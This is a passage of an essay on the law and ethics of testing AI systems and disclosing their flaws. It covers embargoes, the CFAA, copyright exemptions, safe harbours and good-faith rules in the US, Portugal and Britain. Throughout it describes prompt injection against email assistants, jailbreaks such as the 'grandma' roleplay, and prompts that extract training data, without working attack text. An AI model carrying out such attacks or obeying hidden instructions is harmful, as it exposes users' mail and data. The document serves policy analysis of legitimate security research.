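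The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest when a fix is on its way and the embargo is short. An open-ended embargo gives the developer less reason to hurry and gives others more time to find the flaw. CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline fits this evidence better than permanent secrecy or immediate publication, unless attackers are already using the flaw. Users then need to know at once, even if all they can do is turn off whatever is affected.

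### Flaws without a patch and open-weight models

An embargo is hard to justify when no fix is coming, as with many flaws in AI models. At a rediscovery rate of 0.05 per month, someone else is more likely than not to have found such a flaw after 14 months, and the odds keep rising after that.

Secrecy is even less effective for jailbreaks, because many prompts can have the same effect and an attacker needs to find only one. Publishing a jailbreak also helps attackers less than publishing a software flaw, unless the jailbreak works on many models or is much easier to use than others. A prompt that works on every major model and gives useful help with a biological weapon should stay private even though secrecy may fail, because the delay could save lives by giving developers time to add filters.

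Knowing about a flaw can help users even if the flaw remains. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that could not patch PHP to take their systems offline, and the Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia were among those that did. A company could add an approval step for outgoing mail knowing only that hidden text can make its assistant forward messages, so the student's exact wording could stay private.

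Keeping a jailbreak secret protects few people when the model is open-weight. Anyone can download such a model's internal settings, or weights, and an attacker who can alter them has little need for somebody else's jailbreak. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, explain that hackers like these models because they can run them on their own machines and configure the settings. They also report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot change the copies that people already have, so it has to act before release, as Tencent and Moonshot did when they reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models.

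Publishing a prompt injection flaw in an open-weight model is more dangerous, because the person running the model is the victim. A small firm may have built its email assistant on a copy downloaded a year ago, and the developer probably does not know the firm exists. CERT/CC cannot warn the firm privately, so a public notice may be the only way to reach it, but attackers will read the notice too. PHP had much the same problem. Tom's Hardware reported that 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported. ITPro reported that older versions got no official fix, although some people adapted the repair for them.

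For these models, operators could publish a general description of the flaw and a temporary safeguard as soon as the safeguard is ready. An embargo might still give companies that distribute the model or host it for others time to prepare. Waiting beyond that for every copy to be updated would delay publication indefinitely.

### How well the safeguards work

A system that keeps no central store, like FLARE-AI, cannot lose thousands of reports in a single break-in. Cary and Del Rosso argue that a shared US database of flaws and intrusions would be a major target for foreign intelligence services, which could use it to find out which of their operations defenders had noticed. They would rather have CVE numbering authorities confirm and publish flaws faster, so that every defender can read them and fewer remain secret.

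Even without a central database, there are still copies to steal. If the student sends her report to 12 organisations, each keeps its own copy, and the least careful may be the easiest to steal from. Even if each had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. She can reduce the risk by sending the full report only to organisations that can fix the flaw or protect users from it.

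Tiered access lets each reader see only what they need. After the theft, Mozilla reduced the number of people who could see security reports and limited what each of them could do. When security teams share information between organisations, they use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels created in 1999, to tell recipients how widely they may share it. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, by the website security company Akamai, notes that the protocol is not legally binding and works because its users want it to.

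The PHP embargo shows how easily an embargo can fail. The consultant who posted the warning said a contact had told them there was no embargo, and that someone had told the contact the same. Calif mistakenly published a video of a limited demonstration. The security company Chainguard then released the fix publicly more than six hours early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several other researchers and notified the group immediately. None of the three was an attacker. An operator can label each copy clearly and admit fewer people, but cannot make every recipient pass the label on.

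Operators can also publish descriptions without a working attack, which forces attackers to do some of the work themselves, though this may take them little time. The PHP flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate on the afternoon of 20 October, without technical details. About 11 hours later, Amazon recorded the first of several new attempts from different attackers. Amazon could not say whether these attempts would have succeeded against real systems, or whether the leak had prompted them. Leaving out the working attack protects less when the flaw is a prompt injection, because an attacker who knows roughly what the hidden text does can ask a model to help write it. Operators should therefore leave out more detail for these flaws than for flaws in ordinary software, and give engineers the working example privately.

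Access logs help after a theft. Mozilla's logs showed exactly which reports the attacker had opened and when, so its staff could work out which unfixed flaws might be exploited. At HackerOne, logs helped trace what the employee had read. But Mozilla's attacker had access for about a year before anyone noticed, and HackerOne was alerted by a customer. Logs protect reports only if someone regularly checks them for unusual reading, such as an account that opens dozens of reports about products its owner does not work on. Mozilla therefore increased its auditing of privileged users, and it also required them to use two-factor authentication.

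## Permission: when testing an AI system is authorised

Whether opening a file is a crime usually depends on whether the person had permission. Authorisation is permission, from the owner or the law, to access or test a system. A company can authorise testing in a contract with a hired tester or in the published rules of a bug bounty. It also authorises ordinary use when it lets someone open an account.

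Most anti-hacking laws depend on authorisation because a ban on a technique would apply to both the student and the mail thief who send the same email. Motives are hard to prove, and a thief can claim afterwards to have been doing research. Permission usually leaves a record, such as a contract or a web page, that both sides can check before a test begins. But these laws can also catch honest people, such as the Maltese students.

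### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

In the United States, where many leading AI developers are based, the main anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The first version, from 1984, covered only computers that held national security or financial data or that worked for the government. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly every computer connected to the internet, including an AI company's servers.

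The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. A person who guesses a stranger's password to get in acts without authorisation. A person exceeds authorised access when she may use the computer but obtains information in it that she is not entitled to. Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that the Justice Department had pressed a broad reading of this phrase, under which someone who used permitted access for a forbidden purpose could be guilty.

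The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, broke his department's rules by using his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. Six of the nine justices held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular file, folder or database within it. She commits an offence if she takes information from an area closed to her, but not if she enters an open area for a bad reason.

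According to Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, the justices reasoned that under the broad reading, millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens would be guilty of a crime for breaching a computer-use policy. Guilt would also depend on whether an employer had happened to word a rule as a limit on use or on access.

The Court did not settle what counts as a closed gate. A password plainly does, but it is less clear whether a sentence in a contract can. This matters for AI testing because companies forbid many kinds of test only in their terms of service, the contract that a user accepts when opening an account. *Van Buren* makes it much harder to prosecute someone merely for breaking those terms, though it does not rule out every such prosecution.

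### How AI testing strains the rule

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), written before *Van Buren*, warned that studying or testing the security of any working system could breach the Act. The table shows how the law probably now applies to some common tests.

| Test | Who has given permission? | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| The student jailbreaks a downloaded model on her own computer | She owns the computer | No breach |
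| She jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account | The company lets her use the chatbot, but its terms forbid jailbreaks | Probably no breach |
| She sends her email to a mailbox she opened for the test | The company lets her use the assistant and the mailbox | Probably no breach |
| She sends it to a classmate without asking | Nobody | Probably a breach |
| The classmate agrees, but the company has told her to stop | Only the classmate | Risky |
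| She guesses another customer's password | Nobody | Breach |

The Act does not fit jailbreaks well. The student is allowed to send prompts to the company's server and receive its answers. If a clever prompt makes the model write a scam letter, she has obtained text the company did not want her to have, but the model wrote it in reply, so she has not taken it from a closed file or database. A prompt that made the same chatbot return another customer's records would be different, because the company had closed those records to her.

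The test on the classmate's mailbox resembles the theft of records, because the student has no permission to read what the assistant sends her. She could argue that the assistant entered the mailbox and she did not, but this looks weak after *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated an AI assistant as a tool and the person directing it as the one who gains access. However, the person in that case was a customer using her own account, and no court has applied the reasoning to someone who hijacks another person's assistant.

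If the classmate who holds the mailbox agrees to the test, the company that runs the assistant still has not given permission. Courts have not always accepted a user's consent as a substitute for the company's. Power Ventures sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent and carried on after Facebook ordered it to stop, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held it liable under the CFAA.

In March 2026 a district judge applied that precedent to Perplexity, whose browser can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that no court had applied it to AI agents before. Amazon had told Perplexity it did not have permission, and the judge ordered Perplexity to stop. In August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because the customers had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity probably had not. As the law firm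 ZwillGen points out, the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. The 2016 ruling on consent therefore still stands, and a researcher who continues after receiving a letter telling her to stop takes a much larger risk than one who has only ignored the terms of service.

### Prosecution, lawsuits and account bans

A tester who breaks a company's rules could face three different sanctions, and a promise that protects her from one may not protect her from the others.

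| Sanction | Who imposes it | What can lead to it | Does a company's promise prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | A public prosecutor, through a criminal court | Unauthorised access, or producing illegal content | No, though permission given beforehand helps the defence |
| Lawsuit | The company or someone else who suffered a loss | Unauthorised access or a broken contract | Only for claims by the company that made the promise |
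| Account ban | The company alone | A suspected breach of its terms | Only if the promise covers accounts |

The Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A test for racial bias, for example, may not count as security research.

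Under the CFAA, anyone who suffers a loss of at least $5,000 in a year because of a violation can also sue. A company can reach that sum by paying its own staff to respond. The district judge in the Amazon case counted the hours employees spent building tools to detect and block Perplexity's browser toward the loss, and the appeals court did not rule on whether she was right. A company can also sue for breach of contract without using the CFAA. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of vulnerability disclosure, notes that the Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to pursue contract claims.

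Other laws apply even when the tester has permission to use the system. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses researchers who feed an AI system false information. In the "grandma" jailbreak, for instance, a user asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to tell stories about forbidden subjects. In some countries, knowingly prompting a model to produce certain images is illegal even for a tester, and the model's developer cannot waive that law.

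An AI company can ban a researcher's account without going to court, and for many researchers this is the most immediate threat. They use the same accounts for the rest of their work, so losing one over a single jailbreak test could stop several projects.

### The copyright exemption

Researchers also worried about US copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An exemption already covered good-faith security research, and in the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and industry groups asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias, discrimination and other harmful output.

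In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended refusing the request. She recognised the value of the research and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. But an exemption could help only if section 1201 was what stood in the researchers' way, and she concluded that it was not. She examined three barriers that they had described:

- **Accounts.** A login is a genuine access control, and breaking through one could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described using valid accounts in ways the terms forbade, or opening new accounts after a ban. Most district courts that have considered the matter have held that using valid login details is not circumvention.
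- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. Researchers who space out their requests are complying with the cap.
- **Safeguards.** Companies train models to refuse some requests and add filters around them. Users do not need a key to get past these measures, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts already gets through. The system appears to process a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

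The researchers' own evidence suggested that account suspensions were the obstacle. One team that tested jailbreaks on popular chatbots left Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main study because it worked best in Chinese and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. The Register accepted that the suspensions had hampered the work, but saw no sign that section 1201 had deterred anyone. She also noted that the researchers had cited an academic paper acknowledging that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

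The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning good news because the Office had made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* took a similar view. That is fair on copyright, but the Register called the record thin on several points, and her analysis does not cover the CFAA. She added in a footnote that she was not approving of researchers who open new accounts to break a platform's terms. A researcher who opens another account after a company has banned her and ordered her in writing to stay away might still face a lawsuit under the 2016 Facebook precedent.

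The U.S. Copyright Office has since begun its next round. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which she will consider afresh. The security research exemption is among those in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it should continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due by 7 December 2026 and opponents' replies by 22 February 2027. In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to take part in this round if they could show that section 1201 itself obstructs their work, and suggested that Congress might wish to act.

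### What AI companies permit

The fullest comparison of company policies, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024), examined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of the seven prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests in their terms of service. Some had safe harbours, but these mainly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow the rules and still not know whether she was protected.

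The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most accounts. It repeatedly banned an artist who showed that its model could reproduce copyrighted images, and the artist, who got no refunds, soon spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the researchers found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

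These findings rest partly on informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. The researchers acknowledged that their sample left out people who had avoided testing altogether because of legal uncertainty, so it cannot show how much research the policies prevented. The evidence about the policies' wording is stronger because the policies were public.

The 2024 team proposed two commitments, and an open letter published with the study called on companies to adopt them. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules, would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, and would waive terms of service that forbade it. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly,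 respect other people's privacy and usually keep the details secret for up to 90 days. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, although the team thought its scope was still ambiguous.

By 2026 companies were inviting more outside testing, but they still set the terms. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes general jailbreaks. The company also runs a network of outside testers, whom it selects through applications, and it chooses what they work on. CyberScoop reported that some of them contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours a year.

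Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, covers people who test only to find a reportable vulnerability and do only what they need to prove it exists. Under the policy, Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing. The policy also bars them from revealing a vulnerability to the public or a third party without notice from the company. If one of the student's three companies had this rule, she might have to wait for its reply before warning the other two.

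### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January 2026, resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised research. The safe harbour covers behaviour specific to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards, so it applies to many tests that older security policies leave out.

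HackerOne tells its customers not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and if they cannot, they should refer to common practice among security researchers. A company also may not withdraw protection from research it already covered. These rules address the "sole discretion" problem that the 2024 team identified, but they provide no independent judge if the two sides also disagree about common practice.

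Adopting the safe harbour does not add to the list of systems that outsiders may test, so a company could adopt it and still leave its main chatbot off the list. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for traditional software by default in new programmes, but customers must opt in to the AI version. Once a customer has opted in, only HackerOne staff can turn it off.

The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose the student's first company has adopted it, and the company's assistant reads mail held by a separate email provider. The company can authorise her to test the assistant but not to probe the provider's servers. If the provider sued her over authorised research, the company would have to support her, but it could not stop the lawsuit.

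HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI version of its safe harbour. The announcement listed well-known customers, including Anthropic, but did not identify them as adopters. HackerOne's guidance also cites the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the United States Postal Service as organisations that offer a safe harbour, but does not specify whether any of them has adopted the AI version. A tester can check whether a particular company has adopted it by looking for HackerOne's badge on the company's programme page.

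### Should the owner's consent decide?

The case for letting the owner decide is that the owner knows what a test could break. An engineer at the company can tell an outsider which servers handle hospital records, provide a test account filled with invented data, or ask her to wait until a busy period is over. The owner also has to answer to customers if a test exposes their messages. Requiring consent also lets a tester find out whether she is allowed to test before she begins, and a thief cannot get consent after being caught.

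The main objection to requiring permission is that an owner may refuse a test because the result would be embarrassing. Midjourney updated its terms to threaten penalties after the artist published his first findings. The 2024 team also reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Most terms of service exist to deter malicious users, and the team found that OpenAI often enforced its terms laxly against researchers. But a researcher who relies on a company's leniency for a year-long project can lose all of that work if the company becomes stricter.

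Consent also works poorly when a flaw affects several companies. The student would need each developer's permission to confirm that her email works on all three assistants, and the one with the weakest product has the most reason to say no. HackerOne told the Copyright Office about a similar problem, in which a model's developer welcomes research but the firms that run copies of the model do not. A researcher could then have permission to test the developer's model but not to test it in the products people use.

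Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could let universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who gets access. Each organisation would receive an access key, approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse. Meta had already worked with the University of Michigan in a similar way to give researchers access to data about its social media users. The proposal would make it harder for a company to exclude a critic, although the company could still choose only friendly partners. The proposal would also leave out independent finders like the student unless an organisation agreed to sponsor them.

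Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can test a copy on their own computer, and the developer has no account to suspend. The 2024 team found that most outside testing focused on Meta's downloadable models and on OpenAI's, partly for this reason. This pattern would also distort a flaw database, because models that outsiders can test freely would collect more reports. A reader comparing the totals could then mistake models that people were afraid to test for the safest ones.

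## Good faith: judging testers by purpose and conduct

A tester without the owner's permission can still argue that she acted in good faith. Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, so her argument depends on why and how she tested. The argument matters most if she entered a part of the system that was closed to her.

### The US Justice Department's definition

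In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the CFAA against people doing good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. She must also use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of device, machine or online service she tested, or of its users.

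Read literally, the word "solely" would exclude anyone who also hopes for a bounty or a job offer. The department probably did not intend that, since its announcement's example of bad faith is someone who looks for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owners. "Primarily" is looser and lets a researcher also use her results in a thesis or a conference talk. The harm condition depends on how she designed the test, so a careful test that unexpectedly crashes a server could still qualify, while a reckless one that damages nothing might not.

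A test for bias fits this definition poorly, but another part of the policy may protect the tester. Under that part, prosecutors should not charge someone merely for breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service, so a person who tests a chatbot for bias or jailbreaks through her own account may not need to prove good faith.

The student who sent her email to a classmate is in a harder position. The policy directs prosecutors towards people who are allowed to use one email account but knowingly get into other users' mail. That is roughly what she did, so she needs to meet the good-faith definition. Her purpose fits it, and she reported the flaw that evening. But she could have sent the email to a second mailbox of her own, so a prosecutor could reasonably say that she did not design the test to avoid harm.

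According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors should not pursue a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith research. Before charging anyone under the CFAA, they must consult the Justice Department's computer crime specialists. If the specialists advise against a charge, the prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and in some cases get that official's approval.

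These steps make a federal charge against an honest tester less likely, but if a prosecutor charges her anyway, meeting the department's definition is not a defence in court. *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, warns that researchers cannot rely on the policy to protect them from liability, because it has no effect on civil claims. EFF made the same point in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) and added that state anti-hacking laws, some broader than the federal one, still apply. The department can also replace the policy without asking Congress, as it did with its 2014 policy.

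### Portugal's exemption

Portugal has written protection for testers into its criminal law. Previously, any unauthorised access to a system could in principle be a crime, according to ECIJA's *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime*. The government published Decree-Law 125/2025 on 4 December 2025, and it took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). A new article in the cybercrime law, titled "Acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity", exempts unauthorised access and data interception from punishment if the tester meets a list of conditions.

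To be exempt from prosecution under Portugal's revised cybercrime law, a security researcher must act only to find vulnerabilities and improve security. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* explains that she may not seek to make money beyond her normal professional pay. Her methods must be proportionate to her purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists several that would disqualify her, including phishing, other ways of deceiving people, stealing or altering data, and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system to shut it down. She also may not interrupt a service, copy data without authorisation or breach data protection law.

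Under Portuguese law, a tester who finds a vulnerability must immediately report it to the system's owner and to Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre. Accounts in English differ on whom else she must tell. Hackread names the data protection regulator, while Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, names the holder of the data. She would need to check the Portuguese text, because she could lose her legal exemption by reporting to the wrong body. She must keep the findings from everyone else throughout the process, and delete any data she obtained within 10 days after the owner fixes the vulnerability.

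Some of these conditions are awkward to apply to AI systems. Phishing normally means tricking a person with a false message. The student's email tricks an assistant, and a court would have to decide whether that counts. The exemption also covers only vulnerabilities that the tester did not create, according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). The student meets this condition, since the assistants were vulnerable to hidden instructions before she wrote any. A researcher who plants misleading text on the web to give a future model a hidden weakness might not, because the weakness would not exist without that text.

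The exemption works best when a test reaches nobody's personal data. Suppose a tester persuades a company's chatbot to list the names of files in an internal folder. She opens none of the files, saves the list as proof and reports it within the hour. She had no permission to see the folder, but she seems to meet every condition, provided the saved list does not count as unauthorised copying. If she had done the same with the classmate's private message, she would have had to answer for the personal data in it.

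The duty of confidentiality is also a problem for shared databases. If the student reported a flaw in one company's assistant and then sent the details to CERT/CC or to two competitors whose assistants had the same flaw, she could break the condition and lose her protection. She would have to rely on the National Cybersecurity Centre to warn them. It is unclear how long she must stay silent if the owner never fixes the flaw, which is likely for some flaws in models. The 10-day period for deleting data might then never start.

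### The CyberUp principles and the British law they would change

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence even if the person wanted to protect the system. The CyberUp Campaign, a coalition of security companies and other supporters of reform, wants a statutory defence, which is a defence written into law that a defendant can raise in court. In its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026), the CyberUp Campaign proposes four principles for deciding who should succeed:

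| Principle | What it asks | How the student's test on her classmate fares |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and benefit | Did the benefits outweigh the potential harms? | Well, since she exposed one message and found a flaw in three products |
| Proportionality | Did she take reasonable steps to minimise harm? | Badly, since she could have used a mailbox of her own |
| Intent | Did she act honestly and sincerely to improve security? | Well, since she deleted the message and reported the flaw that evening |
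| Competence | Do her qualifications or memberships suit her to the work? | Badly, unless being a student counts |

A court applying the principles would have to weigh the good results against the bad, whereas a Portuguese court would ask whether the tester broke any condition. Weighing is more forgiving of a single mistake, but it makes the outcome harder to predict, so a tester knows less about her legal position before she begins. The competence principle depends on who the tester is as well as what she did, and the British government's plan for accrediting testers also depends on who they are.

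The campaign's draft amendment is broader than its principles. A defendant would have to prove that her actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified as being in the public interest. The draft does not mention qualifications, reporting or minimising harm, though judges could use the principles to interpret "public interest". The campaign also wants to protect testers from unjust lawsuits, but the defence as drafted applies only to criminal charges.

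Under another clause in the draft, access would no longer be "unauthorised" if the tester reasonably believed that the person in control would have consented, had they known about the access and the reasons for it. This is useful for the student, who may have had good reason to think her classmate would agree. She would still have to consider whether she needed consent from the classmate or from the company running the assistant.

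### Belgium, Germany and other reforms

Reform is uneven elsewhere in Europe. The CyberUp Campaign says Belgium, which published its law in December 2022, has already adopted reforms. Germany's justice ministry introduced a draft law in November 2024 to protect researchers who report flaws to vendors in good faith, but CyberUp listed Germany as still drafting in January 2026.

By April, Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) was reporting that a new CyberUp study listed Germany among the countries where security professionals already had legal protection. The list also included Malta, which the campaign had also described in January as drafting legislation, and Hong Kong, where its submission mentioned only a law reform commission's recommendation. The list therefore seems to mix laws with proposals, so it does not show that a German court would acquit a tester.

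Some countries have left prosecutors to judge good faith. In evidence to British MPs, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026), John Child, professor of criminal law at the University of Birmingham, said that Dutch officials took this approach after a scandal over the hacking of public transport cards. He also said that French law makes an exception for legitimate security work. The Dutch approach gives a tester about as much certainty as the American policy does.

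### Hard cases

The other systems contain something close to each element of the American definition, so the table applies those elements to five difficult cases. It assumes that the finder had no permission to access the system.

| Case | Purpose: to find and fix flaws | Conduct: designed to avoid harm | Results: used for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands payment before giving details | Fails if she planned it from the start | May pass | Fails while she withholds the details |
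| Copies 500 messages when one would prove the flaw | Doubtful | Fails | Depends on what she does with the copies |
| Publishes without telling the developer | May pass | May pass, if the test itself was careful | Disputed |
| Sells the flaw to a broker | Fails if she planned to sell | May pass | Fails if the buyer keeps the flaw secret |
| Saves an illegal image as evidence | Passes | Fails | Passes, but this gives her no protection |

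#### Demanding payment

Suppose the student writes to a company, "I have found a way to read your customers' mail, and I will explain it for £5,000." If she adds that she will otherwise sell the method to criminals, this is extortion, which the Justice Department treats as bad faith even when the person calls it research. Without the threat, the case is less clear. She is withholding the flaw from the only people who can fix it, so she is not yet making anyone safer, but the company can refuse and be no worse off.

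A request for a reward after a full report is different, because the company can fix the flaw whether or not it pays. The Maltese students, who emailed their findings and asked for a reward, would have had a reasonable argument under the American definition. The same argument would probably have failed in Portugal, because they asked for money and one of them briefly altered the app. Portugal's ban on economic advantage means judges need not decide whether a request was really a threat, but it also excludes people who only hoped for a cash reward.

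Bug bounties mostly avoid this problem because the company has already offered payment and permitted the test. A tester who follows a bounty's rules does not need Portugal's exemption.

#### Copying more than the proof needs

Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, allows only actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability may exist. Proving a conventional flaw usually takes little. If changing a number in a web address opens another customer's invoice, that one invoice is enough proof, and a tester who downloads 500 would need to justify it.

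Flaws in AI models make the minimum harder to define, because engineers also want to know how often the flaw appears. If the student's email works in 7 of 20 attempts, she has to run all 20 to report that rate. She would collect seven private messages if she used the classmate's mailbox, but none of anyone else's if she used her own. A rarer flaw could take hundreds of attempts. Good faith therefore allows many attempts, but it requires a mailbox of invented messages where possible.

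Testers sometimes cannot avoid exposing personal data. A researcher who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot repeat its training data cannot choose whose data appears. She may need many samples to show that the problem is common, and any of them could contain a stranger's telephone number. She could count the samples that appear to hold personal data, keep a few as proof with the details blacked out, and delete the rest. Even then, she would struggle under Portugal's rules if a court treated each of the chatbot's answers as a breach of data protection law.

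Deleting data protects the people it describes, but it also removes evidence of how much the tester took. If the student deletes everything after the fix, she cannot show that she read only one message. A log with times and message counts but no message text would let her prove this, and the company's own records could confirm it.

#### Publishing without reporting

A person who posts a working jailbreak on social media without telling the developer might say she wanted to warn the public. The American definition contains no explicit duty to report, so she could argue that publication promotes security, particularly if developers had ignored her earlier reports. The argument would fail in Portugal, where testers must report immediately and keep their findings confidential.

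Macau's *Lei 4/2020* (Official Gazette, 2020) goes further by making it an offence to unlawfully expose a serious computer security vulnerability. A rule like this can apply even to someone whose test was lawful, such as a person who tested a product on her own equipment.

Whether publication shows bad faith should depend on what readers can do with the information. If the tester describes the danger and explains how to switch off the affected feature, users can protect themselves at once. Such a post is evidence that she wanted to protect people, even though she bypassed the developer. If she posts the exact text of the student's email while three companies are still unaware of it, thieves benefit first. That is weak evidence of bad intent, since many people post carelessly, but it clearly fails any test based on conduct.

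#### Selling to a broker

Vulnerability brokers buy undisclosed flaws and resell them. Under the American definition, whether a sale is in good faith depends on how the information is used. A buyer who tells the developer about the flaw, or uses it to protect its own customers, might be promoting security, but one who supplies an intelligence agency probably is not, because the agency can use the flaw only while the product remains unsafe.

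A finder often does not know whether a buyer wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. If she accepts a high price on condition that she never tells the developer, she has good reason to suspect the buyer wants to exploit it. Portuguese courts do not have to examine this question, because the law there does not allow her to seek any profit from her access.

The student's plans can also change. She might test the assistant in order to report the flaw, then accept a broker's offer a week later. The American definition requires both a good purpose when accessing the system and good use of the results, so she would lose its protection by making the sale, even though she did no further hacking.

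#### Illegal images as evidence

A tester checking an image generator's safeguards might find that one prompt produces a sexual image of a child. With most flaws, she should save the output and attach it to her report, but saving or sending this image may be a crime even if she only wants to get the flaw fixed.

None of the good-faith rules helps her, because none covers offences involving abuse images. The American policy concerns charges under the CFAA, Portugal's exemption covers unauthorised access and interception, and CyberUp's defence would apply to charges under the Computer Misuse Act.

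A tester whose work produces an illegal image should stop testing, avoid copying or forwarding the image, and contact the authority that handles such material in her country. She can usually record the product, its version, the time and the account she used, which may let the developer find the output in its own logs. This leaves her with weaker evidence than she would have for any other flaw, and makes her account harder to check. But a general exception for people who said they were testing would be worse, because it would give anyone found with such images an obvious excuse.

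### Can purpose be proved except by conduct?

A court cannot observe a tester's purpose directly, so it must infer it from her own account and from what she did, wrote or said before, during and after the test. Joana Bernardo, a lawyer at the Portuguese firm VdA, describes her country's exemption as available to a hacker who claims that their aim is to find vulnerabilities and disclose them responsibly. If that claim were enough, the mail thief could qualify as easily as the student.

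The claim alone is never enough, because the exemption also requires an immediate report, proportionate methods and no damage, all of which a court can check. Inês Antas de Barros, another VdA lawyer, emphasises that the law aims to make organisations more resilient but warns that applying it may carry risks.

This suggests a simpler rule that would ignore purpose and protect anyone who takes no more than they need, causes no damage and reports the flaw at once. Suppose an employee of a rival company tests the student's assistant because he wants to embarrass its maker. If he uses his own mailbox, reports the flaw within an hour and waits for the fix before publishing, users are as safe as if he had acted out of kindness, so it is hard to see what society gains by punishing him for spite.

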